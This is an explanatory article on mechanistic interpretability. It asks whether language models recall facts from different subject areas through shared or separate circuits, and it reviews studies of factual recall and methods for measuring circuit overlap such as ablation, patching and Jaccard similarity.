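# Do Language Models Use Shared or Separate Circuits for Different Subjects?

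## Subject areas, facts and circuits

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns facts from the very large amounts of text it is trained on, and it can complete a sentence with a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call this factual recall. The facts come from many subject areas, or domains, such as chemistry, geography, history and sport. The network might retrieve them all with one set of internal parts, or it might use different parts for different subjects. Researchers can investigate this with tools from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour.

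Venkatesh (2026) compiled 493 facts in ten domains for *Architecture, Not Scale*, a study of how the design of a model's attention mechanism affects its circuits. For example, a model should complete "The chemical symbol for gold is" with "Au", "The Nile River is located in" with "Egypt", and "World War II ended in" with "1945". Every answer is a single token, the unit (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in which a model reads and writes text, so one prediction is enough to tell whether the model has the fact.

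A fact of this kind consists of an entity (gold), a relation (chemical symbol of) and an answer (Au). Papers usually call the entity the "subject", in the grammatical sense, but "entity" avoids confusion with subject areas.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

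A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. The model predicts "Egypt" at the last word of the prompt, "in", so something has to bring information about the Nile forward to that position. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) process the information at one position at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in a form that, slightly simplified, is

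$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is a token's residual stream as it enters the layer, and each head $h$ also reads the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. Because each component adds its output to the stream, it can influence any later component, not only those in the next layer.

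Each MLP block contains a hidden layer of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models that have between 234 and 1,188 components (heads and whole MLP blocks) and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Neurons outnumber components several hundredfold, so a finding about components and a finding about neurons can disagree without either being wrong.

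### Superposition

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, one for rivers, say, and another for metals. Mostly they do not. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions to put them in. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the space of activations that often matches a recognisable concept. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$, the activation vector is the weighted sum

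$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

and when there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with a network that has two dimensions for representing colour. Red can be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), with one neuron each, but this leaves no neuron for a third colour. If green is represented as (0.7, 0.7), both neurons respond to green as well as to their own colour, and anyone who reads the first neuron as a red detector will find 0.7 of "red" when only green is present. This false signal, called interference, does little harm as long as few features are active at once, because (0.7, 0.7) then almost certainly means green rather than weak red and weak blue together. The type of decoder also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses two features that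 share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each.

The first evidence that superposition occurs came from very small networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in such networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and wrote that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition occurs either. Shi and colleagues point out that if features have perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, each neuron will respond to several features even when the network has enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

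Two subjects can therefore use the same component for different functions. One MLP block can contain some directions that matter for chemical symbols and others that matter for rivers. Li and Subramani draw the same conclusion about tasks in general, noting that two tasks that use different features in the same head or MLP block will inevitably have that component in common. So if the gold prompt and the Nile prompt both depend on the MLP block in layer 10, for example, that alone doesn't show whether the block does the same job for both.

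### Learned features

Researchers try to undo superposition by training a second, much wider network alongside the model. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP block does: it takes the block's input and predicts its output. Dunefsky and colleagues train theirs to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

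where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises having many features on at once. When they examined 50 random features of each kind from a small model, without knowing which method had produced which, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

Such labels deserve some suspicion, because a feature can have a good description in words and still play no part in the model's computation. Shi and colleagues also report that other researchers forced the directions of some sparse autoencoders to stay close to their random starting values, and found that these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The label "chemistry feature" is convincing only if changing the feature also changes the model's answers about chemistry.

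### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a small set of parts (components, neurons or features) and their connections that causes a behaviour. Researchers show that a part matters by interfering with it.

Ablation switches a part off. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, which removes everything the part contributes and may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a collection of prompts. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, this deletes only the information that varies across the collection. The choice of prompts therefore matters when comparing subjects. An average over geography prompts keeps any signal meaning "this is geography", while an average over prompts from all subjects removes much of it. Either kind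 of ablation tends to hurt a model somewhat, whatever the removed parts do, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with a control in which they ablate the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same type.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one part's activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. With "The Nile River is located in" and "The Amazon River is located in", patching will reveal a part that identifies the river but not one that only signals that the answer should be a country, because the latter's activation is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give this warning in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, using a pair of politicians as their example. A circuit found by patching between two geography prompts may therefore lack the parts that geography shares with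 other subjects, or the parts that are specific to geography.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the answer on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs by replacing the model's MLP blocks with transcoder features while keeping its attention patterns fixed. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and the other runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path cut the score for "basketball" sharply and affected the other path much less, so the two work in parallel. The method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular words, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology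 of a Large Language Model*, got satisfying insight from it on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Three possible answers

The model might use one shared mechanism for every subject. Activity within that mechanism would still have to differ between questions about gold and the Nile to produce different answers. Or the model might use separate mechanisms, with different heads, neurons or features for chemistry and history. The third possibility is that it applies shared steps to different stored content, much as one search procedure can run over many records.

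An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests how that third arrangement might look. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The step from a place to its capital still worked with the new content. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, so the step is not completely independent of the content. Both prompts are about geography, so the experiment does not show whether chemistry would use any of the same steps.

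The three answers imply different amounts of overlap (the share of parts two subjects have in common) and different damage from ablation.

| Answer | Overlap between two subjects | Damage from ablating the parts found for chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | High for components, neurons and features alike | Chemistry, geography and history all suffer about equally |
| Separate mechanisms | Close to that of randomly chosen sets | Chemistry suffers, and the other subjects lose no more than under random ablation |
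| Shared steps, different content | High among the parts that carry out the steps, low among those that hold the facts | The shared parts hurt every subject, the parts holding content hurt chemistry alone |

Superposition makes these expectations harder to tell apart when comparing whole components. If chemistry and history had entirely separate features that happened to lie in the same MLP blocks, the two subjects would overlap heavily in their components, and zeroing those blocks would damage both. This would match the pattern in the first row, even though the second row describes the model. Comparing smaller units avoids this problem but creates another. If every fact had its own neurons, a chemistry prompt and a history prompt would share very few neurons, but so would two chemistry prompts, so it would be wrong to speak of chemistry neurons. A subject has its own circuits only if prompts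 within it share clearly more units with one another than with prompts from other subjects.

### What else differs between two subjects

Even a clear difference between chemistry prompts and history prompts may have little to do with subject matter, because the example prompts differ in several ways at once.

| Prompt | Subject area | Relation | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical symbol for gold is | Chemistry | Chemical symbol of | Symbol |
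| The Nile River is located in | Geography | Location of | Country |
| World War II ended in | History | End date of | Year |

More prompts of the same sort would not separate subject from answer type. Venkatesh's five sample prompts for history all have a year as their answer, so neurons that respond to all five could be history neurons or could just as well be neurons for producing years. Venkatesh was comparing model architectures and so did not design the set to separate the two. Other prompts in the same collection suggest a better test. "The iPhone was first released in" also calls for a year, but it belongs to technology. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Sushi originated in" call for countries, as the Nile prompt does, but come from the lists for notable people and for food. If the parts of the model that produce "1945" are also used for the iPhone prompt but not for a history question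 whose answer is a person, the division follows the answer type.

There is reason to take this worry seriously. The Michael Jordan graph contains a path whose only effect is to make the answer a sport. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the Llama-2 models for neurons that respond to one relation regardless of the entity. The sets they found for different relations often overlapped, including in cases where the relations start from the same type of entity (a company's chief executive and its headquarters) or end in the same type of answer (a company's chief executive and a person's father, both people).

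Language is a separate variable from subject, though some studies call languages "domains". A French sentence about the Nile is still about geography. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and could change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word it applied to, or the output language, each without disturbing the other two. Studies of facts also find a mix of shared and language-specific processing. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), which covers ten languages, concludes that models represent entity and relation in a form common to the languages but extract the answer in a language-specific way. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) tracked the correct answer through the layers of two models, BLOOM and LLaMA2, and found that the English word and its equivalent in the language of the prompt first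 rise together in the ranking of candidates, then diverge in later layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and, in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also found very similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers. Sharing across languages is weak evidence for sharing across subjects, because two languages can express the same fact, while chemistry and geography consist of different facts.

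## How a model recalls a fact, step by step

### From "Nile" to "Egypt"

In "The Nile River is located in", the entity comes before the relation. Attention heads can't use later tokens, so when the model processes "River", it has no information about which fact it will need. That could be the country, the river's length or the sea it flows into. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) describes how a model handles this in three steps, usually called enrichment, relation propagation and extraction. Most later work on factual recall starts from this account.

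Enrichment happens at the last token of the entity's name. In "Nile River", that token is "River", which could refer to any river, but attention heads can bring in "Nile" from the token before. MLP blocks in the early and middle layers then add attributes of the Nile to the vector, such as Egypt, Africa and Cairo. The procedure could be the same for every subject area, because a head can join the tokens of a name without distinguishing a river from a chemist, and one MLP block can hold facts about both. The attributes differ, though, so at least some neurons must respond differently to the Nile and to gold.

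In relation propagation, attention heads copy information about the relation into the vector at the final token, here "in". That vector then represents something like "the answer is a place". Again, the copying could work the same way in all subject areas, while the copied relation must differ between "located in" and "chemical symbol for". But that difference need not follow subject areas, since rivers, battles and company headquarters all have locations.

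Extraction happens in later layers, where attention heads at "in" attend to "River", select the attribute that fits the relation, and add it to the final token's vector. This raises the score for "Egypt". The evidence suggests that storing facts and reading them out are not cleanly split between the MLP blocks and the heads. If they were, the same heads could serve both chemistry and geography.

### Causal tracing and blocked attention

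The early evidence for this sequence came from models that are now old and small. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a method they called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and they saved all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of the entity's name, so that the model usually lost the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single saved activation. The importance of that activation is the amount of probability it wins back for the correct answer $o$:

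$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{noise, one activation restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the entity's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of an MLP block at that token, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for attention. At the final token of the prompt, restoring attention had the larger effect.

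They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the entity and that attention then copies the result to the end. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, a fact's position within the middle layers would not depend on its subject, and looking for a chemistry layer would be pointless. The experiment does not establish this, because it averaged over 1,000 mixed facts. The average shows where recall happens in general, and it would look much the same if chemistry peaked in layer 13 and geography in layer 17.

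To trace how the information moves, Geva and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of several layers. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, taken from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues had built. Blocking attention to the entity in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final token before the entity's information does, whichever comes first in the prompt.

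To test enrichment, they converted the vector at the entity's last token into a ranking of words, as a model does after its last layer, and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that the conversion into words is approximate, especially in early layers, but these ablation results don't depend on reading any individual word correctly.

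Extraction was less uniform. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's own vector, so the heads were selecting an attribute rather than passing on the most prominent one. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head also contained the link between entity and answer. Attention heads thus seem to store some facts as well as extract them, and the heads that store facts may be useful for only some facts.

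How well this carries over to newer models is less certain. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* describes a similar three-phase pattern on three reasoning datasets, in which the model enriches the entity, retrieves and re-ranks candidate answers, then combines them. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP blocks at the entity's last token. The order of the steps may generalize better across models than the kind of component that performs each step.

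### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several mechanisms contribute to extraction in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each mechanism raises the right answer's score for a different reason, and that answer gets the highest score because their contributions to it add up. This is looser than the three-step account makes extraction sound, which is like a lookup with two keys, the Nile and location, that returns one entry.

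Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of a possible answer $a$ is the sum of what each component $c$ contributes to it at the final token:

$$\text{score}(a) \approx \sum_{c} u_a \cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is the component's output and $u_a$ is the direction the model associates with the word $a$. An attention head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could split a head's contribution into a part from the entity and a part from the relation. For the Nile prompt, the four mechanisms they describe would work as follows.

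- Entity heads (the paper calls them subject heads) attend to "River" and raise the scores of things connected with the Nile.
- Relation heads attend to "is located in" and raise the scores of many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP blocks at the final token also raise the scores of many countries.

As an invented example, suppose the entity heads add 2 to the scores of "Egypt", "Cairo" and "Africa", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Egypt", "France" and "Brazil". "Egypt" then scores 4 and the other words score 2. Neither group of heads could have given the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2, one point if it is divisible by 3, and then subtracting 1.5. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, because only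 they pass both tests.

Because the mechanisms are independent, they operate even when they don't help complete the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", an entity head still raises the score for "basketball". The relation heads hardly depend on the entity. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the most important relation heads with outputs from other prompts, average performance did not fall. Patching between two similar prompts can therefore miss components such as relation heads.

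On the additive account, the components that respond to "is located in" should work the same way for every river and building, while those that respond to the Nile have to draw on facts about the Nile. Chemistry prompts would need scores for symbols where geography prompts need scores for countries. But a single head can serve more than one relation, and Chughtai and colleagues found one that mattered for both sports and countries.

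Their evidence is limited because the dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted a fact as known if the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggested that the relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models, so the clean separation of the two halves may be partly a property of small models.

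### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

Neither account explains enrichment itself. The MLP blocks somehow turn "Nile River" into a vector from which later heads can extract "Egypt". If researchers could work out how this happens, they could see directly whether the model uses the same mechanism for rivers and metals. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to do this for one kind of fact. In *Fact Finding*, they studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports (baseball, basketball or American football) each of 1,500 athletes plays.

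Google DeepMind's researchers had considerable success in finding where the recall happens. Attention in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, gathers the tokens of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a small number of later heads, chiefly head 20 in layer 16, read it out. The researchers checked this by replacing parts of the model with simpler substitutes and measuring how often the right sport still ranked first. Accuracy was 98% when they replaced the whole readout with a fixed linear function built from the weights of that one head. Keeping this replacement, they also removed the text before the name and averaged out all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy then reached 94% if enough MLP blocks remained, and 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6.

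The text before the name had little effect, so the model retrieved the sport from the name "Michael Jordan" even without a question about sport. This supports the idea that enrichment begins with the entity and doesn't depend on the relation. It also means that the question can't activate a separate "sports circuit" at this stage, although the model might still process athletes and rivers differently because of their names.

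The lookup was much harder to explain. No single token determines the sport, since Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball but someone called Michael Duncan might not. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise combinations such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly add everything the model knows about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. Google DeepMind researchers ablated the neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally did not matter for another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft (1984) and the year he played in the Olympics (1992), and the researchers suspected that this was because both answers are years.

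A second hypothesis was that the first few MLP blocks convert each name into an arbitrary code, or hash, that resembles no other name's code, and that later blocks use this code to look up facts. If this were strictly true, the sport would be unreadable until the lookup began. But a simple classifier got better at reading it fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger improvement between layers 4 and 5. The researchers thought a weaker version of the hypothesis might be partly true, but found it very hard to test.

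The researchers found one neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players than to others. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss (a measure of its error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the neuron clearly contributed. But it was one of about 50,000 neurons in the five blocks, and on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External links". The researchers could not give a comparable description of most of the computation.

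Google DeepMind later argued that this failure was to be expected. An algorithm can be interpreted when it passes through meaningful intermediate stages, as when an image classifier detects edges before objects. Pure memorisation has no such stages. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help predict where Donovan Mitchell plays, so the network has no general property to compute along the way. Each neuron acts as a small table of values (3 for one athlete, 1 for another), and the values from all the neurons happen to add up to the right answer for each athlete. There may be no shorter way to describe such a neuron than to list its values.

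If this is right, it may be impossible to tell a model's chemistry lookup from its geography lookup by how they work. Both would be sums of arbitrary tables, and they could differ only in which neurons hold the entries. However, the argument is strongest for completely arbitrary facts, and the experiments covered one relation with three possible answers in one model.

### More than one route to the same fact

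The sequence of enrichment followed by extraction also suggests that each fact has a place in the network. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this on two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly and searched for a minimal set of layers that the entity's vector had to pass through.

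In the example prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the first operation, *lock*, copies Merkel's vector after a chosen layer into all the higher layers, so that it doesn't change any further. The necessary processing ends at the lowest layer where the vector can be locked and the model still answers "German". The second operation, *isolate*, tests which of the layers up to that point the model needs. A chosen set of layers processes Merkel's vector, while every layer in between receives activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer would be "English". If the model still answers "German", it can do without the layers in between. The search starts at the input and, at each step, skips as many layers as it can without changing the answer.

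| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the input embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The results fit part of the standard account well. The model usually finishes processing the entity early and takes several layers to do it, as enrichment would predict. The skipped layers challenge that account less than the paper's title suggests, at least for LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers.

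The boundary between enrichment and extraction is less clear, because the two stages overlap in time. If later tokens only read a finished vector, that vector should be enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all the higher layers while giving the lower layers the data about Bill Gates, and LLaMA lost the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In those cases, the later tokens also depended on information from earlier stages of the path.

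The alternative paths are harder to interpret. Hochman and colleagues found them by letting the search end at any layer, and these paths are longer and much deeper than the main ones. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still yielded the fact. The greedy search did not try every combination, so many more paths may exist. But the experiment only shows what the layers can do when an experimenter forces the information through them. The paper leaves open whether a model ever uses these paths in normal operation or whether they are left over from training.

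Redundancy makes subjects harder to compare. A researcher who removes the layers on one route may see little damage because another route supplies the fact, and may wrongly conclude that the first route was unimportant. A search could also return the early route for a chemistry fact and the deep route for a geography fact, even if both routes were available for each. Finding the same layers for two subjects would also be weak evidence of a shared circuit, since the average LLaMA path contains only about five layers, all near the bottom of the network, and facts from any two subjects are likely to share some of them. Hochman and colleagues found different patterns of layer use for different relations, but the ranking of relations by path length was inconsistent between the two models.

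### The gold prompt

In "The chemical symbol for gold is", the question comes before the entity. The model has already read "chemical symbol for" when it reaches "gold", so attention heads can bring that context to the entity before enrichment begins. Enrichment could then favour the metal over the colour or the medal. With the Nile, the entity came first, so enrichment had to cover any question that might follow. This difference comes from word order rather than subject, since "The symbol of the Nile's country" is about geography but also puts the question first. It is unclear how much the order matters in practice. Hochman and colleagues compared the two orders and found no strong trend, but their sample was small.

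If "gold" is a single token, the model has fewer tokens to combine than for "Nile River". MLP blocks then add attributes such as metal, jewellery and Au. At the final token, "is", the additive account predicts that relation heads and MLP blocks will raise the scores of many chemical symbols, perhaps Ag, Fe and Cu as well as Au, while entity heads will raise the scores of things connected with gold. Both effects would raise Au's score. Each step has a counterpart in the Nile prompt, and the same components could perform it with different content.

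Chemical symbols may still differ from locations in how much a model has to memorise. Google DeepMind distinguishes pure memorisation from memorisation with rules of thumb, as in English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "child" is an exception. Many chemical symbols also follow a rule of thumb, such as O for oxygen, C for carbon and N for nitrogen. A model could handle those partly with a shared step that copies the first letter, which would not help it find which country a river is in. It would have to memorise the symbol for gold separately, because Au comes from the Latin *aurum*.

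## Measuring overlap and testing it by ablation

The model may process the gold prompt and the Nile prompt through the same attention heads and MLP blocks, with different content at each step. To check this, researchers first measure how much the parts that matter for one subject overlap with those that matter for another. They then ablate the parts found for each subject and measure how much the model's performance drops on every subject.

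### From prompts to an overlap score

The procedure starts with a set of prompts for each subject. Researchers give every part of the model a score for how much it contributes to the right answers, average the scores over the subject's prompts, and keep the $k$ parts with the highest averages. The parts can be components, neurons, features, or the connections between them (papers call these edges). This gives a set $A$ for chemistry and a set $B$ for geography. Their Jaccard similarity, or intersection over union, is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

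$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In an invented example, a model has 10,000 features, of which 200 matter for chemistry, 200 matter for geography, and 40 matter for both. Together the two sets contain 200 + 200 − 40 = 360 features, so $J$ = 40/360 = 0.11. The 40 shared features make up 20% of each set, so a Jaccard score is lower than the percentage most people would have in mind.

The formula ignores the 9,640 features that are in neither set. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022), which applies the same measure to networks, explains that if joint absences counted, two very different networks would seem similar merely because both have few connections. In the example, about 97% of all features are either in both sets or in neither, and almost all of these are in neither.

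The most direct way to score a part is to patch or ablate it and measure the change in the answer. This takes a separate run for each part, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Neel Nanda therefore introduced a shortcut in 2023, edge attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from gradients (how fast the model's error changes when a component's input changes slightly). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, refined it. Their score for the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

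$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{t}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt in vector form and $x'$ is an altered prompt with a different answer, for example one that names another capital city. The outputs of $u$ on the two prompts are $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the error $L$ at the input of $v$. With $m = 1$ this is Nanda's version, which uses the gradient only at the original prompt. If the error is flat there, the connection scores close to zero even when it matters a lot. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradient over five points between the two prompts.

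The scoring method and the cut-off both affect which parts end up in the set. For example, Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict steps of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections ran through them and kept the top ten. On proofs that both models got right, the two lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.666. But many heads had equal counts, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which tends to put the same heads into both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the similarity fell to about 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. They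 were comparing two models rather than two subjects, but ties can affect the overlap between any top-$k$ lists in the same way.

### Chance overlap

Two sets can have parts in common by luck. Suppose someone draws geography's $k$ features at random from the $N$ features in the model. Each draw has a probability of $k/N$ of landing in chemistry's set, so on average the sets have $k^2/N$ features in common. Subtracting these from the $2k$ features in the two lists gives the size of the union, and the expected similarity is approximately

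$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

In the example, this is 200/19,800, or about 0.01. Random sets would share about four features, and rarely more than ten, so an overlap of 40 is far above chance.

The same score can mean something different for larger units. The smallest model that Li and Subramani compared has 234 components. If a researcher keeps 50 of them for each subject, chance overlap is 50/418, or 0.12, and a measured overlap of 0.11 would be no evidence of sharing. Scores for components and features are therefore not comparable unless each is reported with its own chance level.

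Beating chance is also easy, because the calculation assumes that every part is equally likely to make the list, when some parts score highly on almost any text. Hanna and colleagues compared nine tasks in GPT-2 small, including matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she" for a profession, and naming the country a capital belongs to. Every pair of tasks had a component overlap of at least 0.25, but most of the circuits were nearly useless for each other's tasks. Connection overlap was much lower, often between 0.05 and 0.15. For chemistry and geography, a stricter baseline than random sets would be each subject's overlap with a task that requires no facts, such as verb agreement.

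Sheng and Fu tried another strict baseline on their proof models. They grouped the connections by layer, component type and similar properties, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each model and found an overlap of 0.163. Groups drawn at random, weighted by their scores, had an overlap of 0.155, so nearly all of the overlap could have come from a general tendency for certain groups to score highly.

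### Sets of different sizes

The sets have equal sizes only if the researcher fixes $k$. Many studies keep every part above some score, or look for the smallest circuit that still performs the task. One subject then often has a larger set than the other. If chemistry has 200 features and geography has 800 that include all of chemistry's, the similarity is 200/800 = 0.25, the highest possible for sets of these sizes. A reader who saw only the 0.25 might conclude that the two subjects are mostly separate, even though chemistry shares all its features with geography.

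Directed containment avoids this by dividing the common parts by the size of one set at a time:

$$C(A \to B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad C(B \to A) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Here all of chemistry's features belong to geography's set, so the first value is 1 and the second is 0.25. Jaccard similarity is never higher than the smaller of the two. Containment also has a chance level, which depends on the size of the containing set. If geography's set included half of all the features in the model, it would contain about half of any random set, so a high value means little when the containing set is very large.

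Another weakness is that both measures treat the most important part and the two-hundredth as equals. Weighted Jaccard similarity uses the scores themselves:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the absolute scores of part $i$ for the two subjects, scaled so that each subject's scores add up to 1. Suppose the 40 common features in the first example carry 60% of the total score for each subject, with the same weight for each feature in both. Then $J_w$ = 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. If they carry only 5%, it is 0.05/1.95, or 0.03. The unweighted score is 0.11 in both cases. Hanna and colleagues suggested a similar remedy, a distance between circuits that takes each connection's importance into account, and they urged researchers to publish the scores along with the circuits.

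### The ceiling

An overlap of 0.11 between chemistry and geography is hard to interpret unless we know how much two samples of chemistry prompts overlap with each other. Parts whose scores lie near the cut-off can drop in or out of the set when the prompts change. A researcher can measure this effect by splitting the chemistry prompts at random and running the whole procedure on each half. If the sets from the two halves have an overlap of 0.13, chemistry and geography overlap almost as much as two samples of chemistry prompts do. If the overlap is 0.60, the subjects differ a great deal.

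This ceiling has to come from samples as large as those used to compare subjects, because scores from fewer prompts are noisier and lower the ceiling. The prompts must also vary. If all the chemistry prompts ask for a chemical symbol in the same words, the results from two halves of the prompts will overlap heavily, but the ceiling will reflect the wording and the relation between element and symbol as much as the subject.

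Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used such a ceiling on a task that needs no factual knowledge. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten filler words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The prompts used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, with a mixed-frequency condition as a control. The researchers drew three independent samples for each condition and ran ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's predictions. Repeating this on five sizes of the Pythia model produced 75 circuits.

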